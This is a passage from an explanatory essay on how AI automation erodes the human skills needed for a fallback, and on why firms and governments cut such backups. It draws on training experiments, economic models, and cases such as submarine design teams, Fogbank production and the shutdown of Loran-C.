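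The experiment covered one course and did not test adults learning a trade over several years. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment closer to working life, in which programmers learned a library, a package of ready-made code. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, AI assistance could affect what they learned, and the outcome depended on how they used it. That fits the student result, where making an attempt first and then taking help with the next step preserved learning.

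A ready answer gets in the way of learning partly because it can keep people from noticing the limits of what they know, and noticing those limits is usually what leads them to study. In five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) with 3,132 participants, which Catrinescu also reports, the share of people willing to answer "I don't know" fell from 35 percent to 1 percent when AI advice appeared automatically. In pooled results from the experiments that offered no reward for accuracy, correct answers fell from 27.5 to 9.2 percent, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a scale of 100. Because the researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was nearly always wrong, the loss of accuracy would be much smaller with a good system.

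Some beginners learn a skill incorrectly. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on medical training, uses the term *mis-skilling* for a flawed ability that is mistaken for real learning. If the insurer's AI system misreads water-damage claims from March to June, a newcomer who learns the job from its decisions will learn the same mistake and repeat it by hand during an outage.

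Asking beginners whether they could cope without AI is unlikely to reveal the problem. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study, from before generative AI reached the classroom, in which 157 first-year medical students examined virtual patients. Between 95 and 98 percent overestimated how well they had done.

Colonoscopy is again the counterexample. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained conventionally, though the study included only six doctors and used past records. The results for the less experienced Norwegians, who improved with AI and were no worse after losing it, are consistent with this. However, each of them had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial and so was past the first stage of learning.

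These tools may suit learners because they leave much of the work to the learner. The AI marks a spot, but the trainee still steers the camera and decides whether the spot is a polyp. A claims system that delivers a finished decision with a paragraph of reasons is closer to the unrestricted tutor. The insurer's three newcomers have only ever checked such decisions, so they are learning under the worse arrangement.

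### Fewer people starting out

Beginners can also fail to learn a trade because nobody hires them into it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied US payroll records up to June 2026, and Catrinescu reports their main figures. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below the level it would have reached if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Employers adjusted through hiring, with little difference in pay.

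The 19 percent is a relative figure, and part of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. From November 2022, employment in this age group fell by 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10 percent in the less exposed ones.

Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the jobs that AI can do are jobs that people can also do from home, and an employer who rarely sees staff in person has a reason to prefer people who need no training. A shift to remote work could therefore reduce the number of young staff in the same occupations even without AI. The European Central Bank examined a similar weakness in youth employment in the euro area and attributed most of it to a cooling economy. It concluded that there is not yet enough evidence to attribute the weakness specifically to generative AI or to remote work. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, judged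 that language models have played a limited role in young people's difficulties.

The payroll data contain one clue that AI contributed to the decline, which is concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself. Where AI mainly assists people, employment is flat or rising. Remote work would not obviously produce that split, though it could still account for part of the gap.

The supply of future experts depends less on the cause of the gap than on how long it lasts, since someone the insurer does not hire in 2026 cannot be a veteran in 2036. Some employers seem to have noticed this problem. IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff, and US employers surveyed that spring planned to hire slightly more graduates than the year before.

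### Where the next seniors come from

Catrinescu's model calculates the consequences for an imaginary firm over several decades. In 2022, juniors do the half of the firm's tasks that follow written rules, and seniors do the half that depend on judgment. AI can do the rule-based tasks competently whatever the user's skill, and the share of tasks it covers grows as the supplier improves its product. The central assumption is that juniors become seniors only by practicing unaided on work the AI does not cover, because practice on covered work builds a fluency that the AI already supplies.

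The flow of new seniors, relative to 2022, is then

(L / L₀) × (1 − u) × (1 − c) / (1 − c₀)

where L is the number of juniors, u the share of their work that they hand to AI, and c the share of the firm's tasks that AI can cover. The subscript marks the values for 2022. In the baseline scenario, u and c both reach 57 percent in 2035, the number of juniors is slightly lower than at the start, and the flow drops to 0.36. The firm forms new seniors at barely more than a third of the old rate while the existing ones go on retiring.

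The firm runs short of seniors in 2032. By 2035 it leaves 1.5 percent of its work undone, and by 2050 about 9 percent. The average junior's skill falls from 0.73 in 2022 to 0.39 in 2035, on a scale where a full expert scores 1. The average junior in 2035 would need nine years of unaided practice to reach senior standard, compared with just under five in 2022.

All these losses occur while the AI is working. Catrinescu does not simulate an outage, but its effect follows from the model's equations, in which a worker without AI produces an amount equal to their skill. If the firm lost the AI in 2035, each junior would produce a little over half of what a junior could produce alone in 2022. The firm would also have about a third fewer seniors to help.

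These figures are uncertain because nobody has measured how quickly AI suppliers absorb work that once needed judgment, and several other inputs are guesses. Across the scenarios Catrinescu reports, the work left undone in 2050 ranges from 1.5 to 26 percent. The baseline gives an employment gap of 8 percent for mid-2026, while payroll data show 19 percent, although a version with stronger AI comes close to the payroll figure. The model includes skill loss among juniors who hand work to AI, but not among seniors, who keep their full skill for an entire career.

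In the paper's baseline, nearly all of the decline in new seniors comes from juniors handing their work to AI, and very little from the shrinking supply of work that AI cannot do. If juniors in 2035 used no AI, the flow of new seniors would be 0.98, almost the old rate. These figures support a more ordinary explanation than the paper's most striking claim, that the career ladder has turned upside down and beginners must now start on the hardest work. In another scenario, the firm gives juniors a fifth of the uncovered work to do unaided, which raises the flow to 0.59 but lowers the firm's output by about 4 percent every year through poorer quality.

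The central assumption is also hard to reconcile with the experiments. Bastani's students lost nothing on material that the AI could have answered for them, provided they did the working themselves. The assumption matters less for fallback, because a fallback team has to do the work that AI normally does. *Flying the needles* tested pilots on something that automation normally handles, and recent practice predicted their performance. The insurer's newcomers could spend ten years on its most difficult disputed claims, become excellent at them, and still be slow to handle a burst-pipe claim.

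## What does the fallback cost to keep, and what does it cost to rebuild?

The insurer's three newcomers would have to settle some burst-pipe claims by hand to get faster at them. The time for this, which they now spend checking the AI system's decisions, is part of what it takes to run the fallback.

The fallback has other running costs. Training takes instructors' time and, in a trade like flying, a simulator. A firm may also have to employ more people than it needs while the AI is working. And it has to maintain its non-AI tools. For the insurer, that means keeping the payment screen working and updating repair price lists that hardly anyone reads.

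Most of the insurer's bill is wages. Its five veterans settle 20 claims a week from scratch, which takes 0.8 of one person's time at their present speed. If the newcomers also had to meet the practice floor of ten claims a month each, they would settle about seven a week between them. If a beginner working full time can settle ten a week, this practice would take another 0.7 of a person's time. Two days of AI-off drills each quarter for all eight people would add 64 working days a year, or about 0.3 of a person's time. Readiness would therefore cost about 1.8 of the team's eight salaries, before any spending on software or teaching. In return, the newcomers would add 30 claims a week to the reserve, raising it from 125 to 155, just above the target of 150.

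### What practice costs in output

The calculation is different where AI assists people instead of working alone. Take a programmer who works r times as fast with AI as without it and spends a share p of her time working unaided. If she produces one unit an hour alone, she produces r units an hour with help. Her average is then (1 − p)r + p, where it would have been r with no practice at all. The fraction of output she loses is

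p(1 − 1/r)

With 5 percent of her time set aside for practice, the results are as follows.

| Speed with AI (r) | Output lost to practice | Share of normal volume if the AI is off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5% | 50% |
| 5 times | 4.0% | 20% |
| 10 times | 4.5% | 10% |

The loss from practice can never exceed the 5 percent of time she gives up, however fast the AI becomes. But the last column shrinks as the AI improves. When the AI makes people ten times as fast, a fully skilled team working without it delivers a tenth of its usual volume, however much it practises. The firm would need ten times the staff to carry on as normal. The insurer would need 25 assessors in perfect practice to settle all 1,000 weekly claims by hand, and it has five who are out of practice. With shortfalls this large, a fallback can only provide a minimum service.

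Maintaining each unit of cover also takes more output as r rises. At r = 2, giving up 2.5 percent of output maintains the ability to deliver half the normal volume, or 0.5 percent for each tenth of normal volume. At r = 10, one tenth takes 4.5 percent, nine times as much.

The formula assumes that unaided practice produces real work, only more slowly. A simulator session produces none, so the firm loses the full 5 percent. At r = 2, that doubles the loss, which is a strong reason to practice on live cases. At r = 10, it adds only half a percentage point, so a firm with very fast AI loses little more by practicing in a simulator, where mistakes harm nobody.

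The table also assumes that people still work as fast as they used to. If they have slowed as much as the insurer's veterans, from 40 claims a week to 25, a team expected to handle 10 percent of normal volume could handle only about 6 percent. The formula doesn't show whether practicing for 5 percent of their time is enough to prevent that.

### Which workers a firm would keep in practice

*Managing the Human Fallback* connects the cost of practice to the skill it preserves. In the model, a worker's skill, s, is the share of a standard workload that the worker completes correctly alone. The AI has two separate properties. Its capability, α, is the share it completes correctly when it works, and π is the probability that it fails. The firm chooses the level of engagement, h. While the AI works, output is

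α + δh(s − α)

where δ measures how much human involvement changes the result. The paper concentrates on workers who are less productive than the AI, so s − α is negative and involving them lowers output. When the AI fails, output is simply s. By the next period the worker's skill has become

s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

where γ is the rate at which skill erodes and φ the rate at which people learn. Skill stays level when h equals γ/(φπ + γ). That threshold rises as the AI becomes more reliable, because rarer failures give people fewer occasions to work alone, and the firm has to involve them more in everything else to compensate.

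The size of the threshold depends almost entirely on the two rates. In one of the paper's illustrations, γ is 0.3 and φ is 0.5. The firm must then route 57 percent of the work through people just to prevent decline if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, and 92 percent if it fails 5 percent of the time. In another illustration, γ is 0.011, φ is 3.4 and the AI fails 72 percent of the time, and the firm needs to route less than half of one percent of the work through people. These values are made up, so the insurer cannot use the model to decide where to set its practice floor.

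The model also makes learning depend on real failures, although a firm can create its own practice by scheduling AI-off drills. Like the diagram of AccComp's loss, it treats reviewing work and doing it as the same kind of engagement.

In the model, a firm whose workers cannot leave would involve its least skilled people most. They have the most to learn, so an hour of engagement adds more skill. The raise that follows is also smaller, because wages in the model rise more steeply at higher skill levels. The firm picks a target skill level, brings people up to it and spends nothing on anyone who would stay above it anyway. By this reasoning, the insurer should give its practice claims to newcomers before veterans.

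The target depends on how often the firm expects the AI to fail later. It doesn't depend on how good the AI's work is when it runs, since the worker contributes nothing to that output in the final period. In the first illustration, the firm invests in skill only if

π₂ > δ / [β(φπ₁ + γ)]

where the subscripts mark the two periods and β discounts the future. With the paper's numbers, the right-hand side is about 10 percent. A firm that expected its AI to fail less often than that would let the skill go. Caosun and Aral call a similar result, in which a firm that looks ahead still chooses long-run skill loss, an "augmentation trap". Failure here includes errors and cases outside the AI's competence, so 10 percent is less extreme than it would be for outages alone. The model also counts only the revenue lost on the failed tasks. An insurer facing fines or the loss of its customers would have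 reason to invest at much lower failure rates.

The pattern can reverse when workers are free to change employers. In the paper's example, two identical firms pay the same wages, roughly as firms with fixed salary bands do. They can compete for staff only by offering jobs that build more valuable skills, so they use engagement to recruit. Engagement then favors people whose skill is close to the AI's level, because involving them loses less output and additional skill is worth more to them on the job market. At the insurer, the interesting claims would go to the five veterans, who might otherwise leave, while the newcomers kept checking.

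Mobility also changes the effect of better AI. With mobility, a more capable system raises engagement because workers have more to learn from it. A more reliable system can raise or lower engagement, and in one of the paper's examples engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time.

### Who pays for a skill that can leave

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that competitive firms will not pay for general training, which is equally useful to other employers. A trained worker can earn the full value of the skill elsewhere, so the firm must match that wage or lose the worker, and either way it recovers none of the training cost. Workers therefore pay for general training by accepting lower wages while they learn, and earn more later. Firms share the cost of training only when the skills are useful nowhere else.

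Much of the skill a fallback depends on is general in this sense. A rival insurer would have just as much use for someone's ability to judge whether a repair estimate is plausible, but no use for their knowledge of this insurer's emergency payment screen. Becker's argument implies that the insurer will readily train people to use the screen but be reluctant to pay for training in judging estimates.

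*Managing the Human Fallback* reaches Becker's result when workers care little about the skills a job builds. Engagement then falls to or below the level a firm with captive workers would choose. When workers care a lot about those skills, the need to attract them can counteract this fall. The paper also cites Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), who showed that firms will sometimes fund general training if pay rises more slowly than productivity, because the firm then keeps part of the gain.

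In one of the paper's examples, one of two identical firms involves its workers fully and builds their skill, while the other leaves everything to the AI and later hires from the same pool of workers when they change jobs. The second firm earns more, 7.732 per worker against 7.465. This 4 percent advantage shouldn't be read as a forecast, because the AI in the example fails 72 percent of the time at first and 48 percent later, which nobody would tolerate in a claims system. But the mechanism doesn't require such an extreme case, since any firm that can hire practiced people from a competitor has less reason to give its own workers practice.

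Both arguments assume that some employer will pay more for unaided skill; the model simply assumes that wages rise with it. If an AI system settles nearly every claim, insurers may stop paying a premium for people who can settle one by hand, since they would see the benefit only in an outage. Newcomers would then have no reason to accept lower pay to learn, or to prefer an employer who offers the practice. Becker's trainees would also stop paying for training, and the skill would disappear unless somebody deliberately funded it.

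### Keeping a submarine design team, or rebuilding one

A firm that lets the skill go saves all these costs until it needs the skill again. US defense programs provide better data than AccComp on the cost of rebuilding a skill, although their work stopped because of a gap in orders rather than automation.

In 2005 the US Navy was winding down the design of its Virginia-class submarines, and for the first time since nuclear submarines were invented, no new design was about to begin. It asked RAND, a nonprofit research organization, whether to keep designers on through the gap or rebuild the teams later. RAND assumed that the next design would start in 2014, last 15 years and take about 35 million hours of work. It then simulated the cost of laying people off, hiring and training replacements, and losing productivity while the replacements learned.

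At the Electric Boat shipyard, letting the workforce shrink added about three years to the design. Keeping 800 designers and engineers avoided the delay and made the whole effort about 10 percent cheaper, even after paying their wages. At the Newport News shipyard, keeping 1,050 was cheapest and saved 36 percent. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) points out that these totals include people the yards needed for other work during the gap, so the number of surplus staff was smaller.

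The savings grew with the length of the gap. If the new design started in 2009, keeping the extra people at Electric Boat would save 0 to 14 percent, depending on the workload. If it started in 2018, keeping them would save 28 to 31 percent.

Some skills would have been very slow to replace, since about a tenth of the technical ones took ten years on the job to develop. RAND therefore advised keeping people from every skill group, so that each would have mentors when hiring resumed. The same reasoning applies to any fallback, because how fast a team can grow depends on how many people are left to teach. The insurer with five veterans can train newcomers next month, but after those veterans retire, it will have to find a teacher first.

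Surplus designers could be kept busy updating existing submarines or designing ones that nobody would build, but Schank and colleagues doubted that this would preserve skill as well as a real new design. They preferred to start designing the next submarine early, in 2009, and spread the work over 20 years. RAND estimated that this would cut costs by a further 17 percent at Electric Boat and 22 percent at Newport News, without paying designers to wait, though the design might be out of date by the time the first submarine went to sea. The insurer must similarly decide whether its people should practice on invented claims or real ones.

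For the Navy's own engineers, RAND estimated that preserving a core design group and its facilities at one research center, Carderock, would cost 30 to 35 million dollars a year.

These figures come from a simulation, and RAND warned that they were not precise enough for a budget. The shipyards that supplied the workforce data would also receive the money for surplus staff. The more basic problem with applying the figures to AI is that the saving depends on using the skill again. The Navy was practically certain to need another submarine, but a firm may never need its fallback.

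Britain's Ministry of Defence let its in-house submarine expertise disperse from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, and industry went through a gap between two design programs. By 2005 the Astute submarines were three years late and almost two billion dollars over budget. RAND considered the loss of expertise an important cause, but one of several. Builders had also started work before the detailed drawings were ready, and at one point had to stop and wait for them. RAND Europe noted that the ministry had cut its design and management staff to save money, yet costs had risen because of inefficient production and increased nuclear oversight. Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005), in *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1*, advised the ministry to keep a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen through future quiet periods.

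### Making Fogbank again

Fogbank is a classified material used in some US nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, then stopped production and dismantled the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a program to refurbish one type, the W76, and needed Fogbank again. But the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

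NNSA knew this was one of the program's biggest risks and had a sensible plan. It would open a new plant early, leaving two years to relearn the process. In the meantime it would experiment in a small pilot plant that had survived the closure and consider a substitute material that was easier to make.

At the start, the agency dropped the substitute for Fogbank, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests, and partly because the agency was confident it could make Fogbank again. An earlier warhead program had already warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". In 2003 the agency stopped work at the pilot plant because it had moved the money to more urgent programs, and it resumed only part of the work the next year. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning how to make Fogbank. In March 2007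 the final batches turned out to be faulty, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

GAO counted 69 million dollars in extra costs. About 22 million was spent solving the production problems and 23 million developing the substitute after all. The remaining 24 million, about a third of the total, kept the Pantex warhead assembly plant in Texas on standby for a year while it waited for Fogbank, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. The 69 million excludes the planned cost of the new plant, so the full cost of restoring production was higher.

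NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said the trouble was normal for any complex new production line, but conceded that losing experienced staff had complicated the work. It also said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center blamed bad management and denied that the country lacked expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argued that production had only ever needed to be given some priority.

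The criticism of management is fair. GAO observed that the plant's late opening matched the program's delay almost exactly, so lost knowledge alone can't account for the $69 million. But NNSA needed the two years of trial production because it could not simply restart an old process with experienced people. If it could have, the late opening would probably have done less damage. The loss was not permanent, but recovery took about eight years, with the original product available for comparison and government funding.

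GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2020) lists reviving dormant production capabilities among the risks to another warhead program. The Naval Submarine League estimated that restarting the makers of submarine reactor components after several years' closure would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and was unsure that it could be done at all.

### Why removing the AI does not bring the skill back

Frimpong's paper *AI Debris* uses the term *capability debris* for the loss of human judgment and expertise that remains after an organization withdraws an AI system. Frimpong distinguishes it from technical debt, the shortcuts in software that create more maintenance work later. Engineers can repair technical debt while the system is running, but an organization has to deal with capability debris after the system is gone, while doing the work without it.

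When an organization switches its AI off, people take the work back, but they have missed years of practice and lost colleagues who left because there was too little for them to do. The people who made Fogbank had retired by the time NNSA wanted them, and building a new plant did not make up for their absence. At AccComp, the accountants still worked there but no longer knew every step of the job.

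Frimpong distinguishes this loss from *procedural debris*, the routines that an organization designed around the AI and keeps after the AI is gone. The two need different remedies. If the insurer's forms still have a box for the system's risk score, someone can redesign them in a week. But restoring the old forms would not help a newcomer who cannot judge the claim.

The paper is conceptual, and its two cases provide little evidence about skill. One is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it penalized women. Frimpong admits that nobody has documented how three years of the tool's scores affected recruiters' judgment. The other is a Dutch system that wrongly flagged families for benefit fraud. The harm to the families and to trust in government is well documented, but the paper includes no measure of officials' skill. The best support for capability debris is still the AccComp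 study, which Frimpong cites.

*Data debris*, another part of the typology, could make retraining more expensive. An AI system's decisions stay in an organization's records, where staff may later treat them as correct. AccComp's accountants could safely learn from the old program's reports because the program had almost never been wrong. But the insurer's files contain months of misread water-damage claims. Somebody would have to correct these before anyone could safely learn from them, and with the system off, only the five veterans could do that, when they would already be busy with new claims.

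## Why is it cut first when budgets tighten?

Suppose the insurer spends 0.3 million dollars a year on its fallback, and there is a 5 percent chance each year of an interruption in which the fallback would avoid a loss of 10 million. The fallback avoids an average of 0.5 million a year in losses, 0.2 million more than it costs, so the insurer should keep it. But the chance of three years passing without any need for it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86 percent, and the chance of ten such years is 60 percent. A manager who serves a three-year term will most likely spend 0.9 million dollars on the fallback without it avoiding any losses in that time.

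If 100 insurers in the same position all cut the fallback, then after three years about 86 of them will have saved 0.9 million dollars each and suffered no harm. To those firms the fallback will look like waste, and their managers can cite one another as proof that the cut was sensible. The other 14 or so will have had at least one bad interruption. Together the 100 firms will have saved 90 million dollars and lost, on average, 150 million, so the fallback was well worth keeping for the group as a whole.

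### The saving shows up and the loss doesn't

The insurer's accounts would show the money saved by stopping drills but not the lost readiness, as with the contact center in Shelby's example. Output figures can also miss the loss. In Catrinescu's model, the firm's capacity for work that AI cannot cover falls 41 percent by 2035, and almost none of that decline shows in output.

Factories have a similar problem with maintenance. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. It treats output as the hours people work multiplied by the capability of the process. Capability builds up slowly through training, maintenance and fixing the causes of defects, and it decays without them.

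A manager who falls behind target can push people to work harder or give them time to improve the process. Improving the process takes months or years to raise output and lowers it in the meantime. Working harder raises output at once, but people soon run out of spare hours and start skipping maintenance and training. Output rises again, because machines keep running when they should be down for servicing. Capability declines only after a delay, which Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period". Output then falls below target again and the manager pushes harder still, a cycle they call the *capability trap*.

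Managers in this situation tend to draw the wrong conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, a team needs six more productive hours per person each week. Under pressure, people find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by quietly dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees six more productive hours and concludes that the team had been slacking, which overstates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. When output falls a year later, the manager is unlikely to connect it with the skipped work.

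The theory grew out of two improvement programs at a carmaker, and the researchers then recognized the same pattern in almost every organization they studied. That is a reason to take the theory seriously, but they were studying companies that struggled to improve, so the cases don't show how common the trap is. *The Capability Trap*, a later paper, applies the idea well beyond manufacturing, including to the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis.

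Neglect of a fallback is harder to notice than neglect of factory maintenance. A neglected machine eventually produces bad parts, and someone has to deal with them. As at AccComp, managers get no such warning about lost skill while the software works, so the neglect has no visible effect until the system is gone.

### Prevention earns no credit

"Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened", a paper by Repenning and Sterman, takes its title from an engineer at a car company. Firms promoted people who rescued troubled projects, and those people then promoted others like themselves. An insurer would probably remember the team leader who got claims moving during an outage, but in most budget meetings managers would have seen a team leader who insisted on drills through five years without an outage as a cost.

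There is better data on this from politics. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It looked at changes within each county, so lasting differences between counties could not explain the result. Where the government spent more on relief after disasters, the president's party gained votes. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes.

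Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than 7 dollars of damage in a single election cycle and about 15 dollars in all. The second figure depends on assumed interest and depreciation rates, and both figures are averages, so the next project in line would probably return less. Between 1985 and 2004 the government nevertheless spent an average of 3.05 billion dollars a year on relief and 195 million on preparedness. Preparedness spending also fell relative to relief, from 28 cents per dollar of relief in the years before the 1988 election to 1 cent before the 2004 election, or 5 cents counting a large new grant program for firefighters that was mostly related to terrorism.

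Prevention projects won no votes even when they began and ended within one presidential term, so the delay in their benefits may not be why voters ignore them. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, for instance as payments to farmers for lost crops. Grants to local governments for clearing debris after a disaster won none. Voters may therefore have been rewarding direct payments more than relief as such.

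The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), also reports that voters are more interested in funding preparedness than legislators typically think. The two findings are compatible, since people can favor a policy without basing their vote on it. The insurer's directors might likewise support the fallback if someone showed them what it could do, and a board of ten people is easier to inform than an electorate.

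### Managers leave before the skill does

Better information would not solve the problem if the person deciding will be gone when the loss arrives. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model someone who chooses how much of a worker's job to hand to AI, knowing in full that this will erode the worker's skill. If S is skill and u the share of the work handed over, output is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

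The first term is what the worker does alone. In the second, α is the help that AI gives regardless of the user's skill, β is the help that grows with skill, and γ makes each further bit of AI use less productive. Skill moves over time towards the worker's full potential multiplied by (1 − u), so a worker who hands over a quarter of the job (u = 0.25) ends up with three-quarters of that potential.

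Handing work over to AI can be rational even if output eventually falls below its old level, because the gains come first and the losses later. Caosun and Aral call this *steady-state loss*. How much of it decision-makers accept depends on how far ahead they plan. In one of their examples, a worker planning a ten-year career would hand over 14 percent of the job and keep 86 percent of full skill. A manager who expects to stay three years would have the worker hand over 26 percent and keep about 75 percent of full skill.

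The paper doesn't report output over time for this example, but we can calculate it from the equations by setting γ to 1, which reproduces those figures. Under the manager's choice, output jumps by about 24 percent when the AI arrives. Three years later, when the manager moves on, it is still about 5 percent above the old level. It falls below that level during the fifth year and settles about 6 percent lower. The first manager's record therefore shows only gains, while the successor inherits the decline. If the worker had chosen, output would have risen by 15 percent at first and settled about 1 percent below where it began.

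Caosun and Aral use the term *augmentation trap* only for cases where the worker ends up worse off over a whole career than if nobody had adopted AI. A trap can arise when a manager with a shorter horizon chooses for the worker, or when skill has a value that the manager ignores, such as helping the worker find another job. Workers who choose for themselves and care only about output cannot fall into one, because they could refuse to use AI. The example above falls just short of a trap because the worker's discounted lifetime output is still slightly higher than without AI. It would become a trap if unaided skill had a separate value of only about 4 percent of a skilled worker's output.

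The model doesn't include outages, but a fallback gives skill roughly this kind of separate value. Being able to settle claims by hand is worth something to the insurer and its customers beyond what it adds to today's output, but a manager judged on today's output will not count that extra value.

The insurer's newcomers have the most to lose. In the model, a team can split permanently when AI helps beginners more than skilled workers. Workers above a certain skill level use little AI and reach their full potential, while those below it hand over more and more of their work until they have no skill left. A shorter planning horizon raises that dividing line, so a newcomer who could have become an expert under a more patient manager may never learn the job.

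Warning the manager does not change this result, because the model already assumes the manager knows that skill will erode. Watching output more closely would not help much either, because output rises at first in every kind of deployment worth adopting, whether or not it later falls.

The size of these effects is uncertain because the learning and forgetting rate is an assumption and the model excludes AI that teaches its users or leads them to develop new skills. If the insurer's reviewers became expert at spotting fraud while their claims handling got slower, the model would include only the slowdown.

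### How a better AI can lower output

Caosun and Aral's model holds the quality of the AI fixed. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows that a better version of the AI can add to the harm from lost skill, though a manager might reasonably hope it would make up for it.

In one model, output depends on the worker's effort plus a contribution from skill and AI together. If skill is fixed, better AI never lowers output, because it makes up for the drop in people's effort. But if effort also builds skill, and skill decays without effort, better AI means fewer people reach the higher skill levels.

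An invented example shows how this can reduce the total. In an office of 100 people, 80 beginners produce 100 units each with AI and 20 experts produce 120 each, for an average of 104. A better AI lifts the experts to 130. The beginners use it to do the same work with less effort, so they still produce 100. But because they practice less, fewer of them become experts, and some years later the office has 10 experts and 90 beginners. The average is now 103, although neither group produces less than before. Aouad and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a total moves the opposite way from its parts because their proportions change.

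Better AI lowers output only if two conditions hold. An improvement in AI must change skill development by a larger percentage than it changes the output advantage of skilled people, and skill must decay quickly enough. The authors think the effect is unlikely for foundational skills, which hardly fade, and more likely for advanced or recently learned ones, such as using a new software library. The effect also occurs only in a middle range of AI quality. Once AI is so good that nobody at any skill level needs to make an effort, improving it raises output again.

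That result assumes an AI that always works. The paper also considers one that sometimes fails, where people must decide how much effort to make before they know whether it will fail. A more capable but equally unreliable AI leads them to make less effort, so there is less to fall back on when it fails. Average output can then drop even if nobody's skill has changed, provided that returns to additional input diminish at an accelerating rate.

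This is all theory, with no estimate of how often real workplaces meet the conditions. It still weakens a common justification for cutting a fallback, that the money would be better spent on a stronger model, because whether that is true depends on how the stronger model affects the people using it.

### Some of the loss falls on other people

In the opening example, the insurer bears the whole 10 million dollar loss. Suppose instead that half of it falls on customers, who pay for hotels and borrow money while their claims wait. The fallback still prevents an average of 0.5 million dollars of harm a year, but only 0.25 million of that would fall on the insurer. Because the fallback costs 0.3 million a year, even a well-informed and patient management would cut it. The insurer would need to bear at least 6 million of the loss for the fallback to be worth its cost. Law and payment can change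 the insurer's share.

Workers bear part of the loss too. Catrinescu estimates that workers financed 93 percent of the cost of building the expertise that AI now replaces, so the firm is giving up something it mostly did not pay for. Other employers also lose. As with Becker's general training, any firm can hope to hire skilled people from elsewhere, but Caosun and Aral point out that if many firms let the same skill fade, too few practitioners may be left to teach it.

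### Three backups that governments gave up

Loran-C was a network of land-based radio transmitters that ships and aircraft in the United States used to find their position. By 2009 most of them had switched to the satellite system GPS. President Obama called the network obsolete, and his administration expected closing it to save $36 million in the first year and $190 million over five years. An expert panel led by Bradford Parkinson, one of the main architects of GPS, had unanimously recommended upgrading Loran as a backup for GPS. The Coast Guard switched off the signal in February 2010.

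In January 2016, an error of 13 millionths of a second in the time broadcast by some GPS satellites disturbed telecommunications equipment for about half a day. In 2018, Congress ordered a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years but did not provide the money to build it, and the deadline passed.

No disaster has shown that closing Loran was a mistake. RTI International, a research institute, estimated in 2019 that losing GPS would cost the United States about a billion dollars a day. A backup that cost 38 million dollars a year to run and prevented that entire loss would pay for itself if GPS failed for one day every 26 years. Loran would have prevented much less of the loss, and the upgrade and new receivers would have cost extra. The case for keeping it was respectable but not overwhelming. However, the official argument for closing it was that few people still used it for navigation,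 while the panel had recommended it as a backup for when GPS stopped working.

**California's mobile hospitals** were part of a stockpile that Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger set up in 2006, when officials feared a flu pandemic. The state spent more than 200 million dollars on three 200-bed field hospitals, about 2,400 ventilators, 50 million protective masks and other supplies. In 2011, facing a deficit of about 26 billion dollars, Governor Jerry Brown ended funding for the stockpile's upkeep. This saved at most 5.8 million dollars a year, or about 0.02 percent of the deficit. The state gave hospitals and local agencies ventilators but no money to maintain them, and masks expired.

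Covid-19 arrived nine years later. By then the state had saved at most 52 million dollars, about a quarter of what the stockpile had cost. In April 2020 it agreed to pay close to a billion dollars for new masks. But the same month it lent 500 ventilators to other states, because its first wave was milder than feared. Southern California ran out of intensive-care capacity that December, and 600 more beds might have helped if there had been nurses to staff them. The masks are the strongest evidence that the cut was a mistake, because hospitals needed them immediately, when buyers around the world were also looking for them.

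Celestial navigation means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars with a sextant. The US Naval Academy dropped its required training in 1998 because GPS was far more accurate and much easier to use. This freed classroom time for electronic navigation. The academy brought the subject back in 2015, with only a few hours of lessons, largely out of concern that an enemy could attack GPS. Most officers who trained in between had never learned the skill.

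The Navy's cut to celestial navigation training did no known harm and cost little to reverse. The US Merchant Marine Academy had kept teaching the subject, so the Navy could still find teachers and current teaching material. The makers of Fogbank had no comparable institution to draw on.

### When cutting is the right decision

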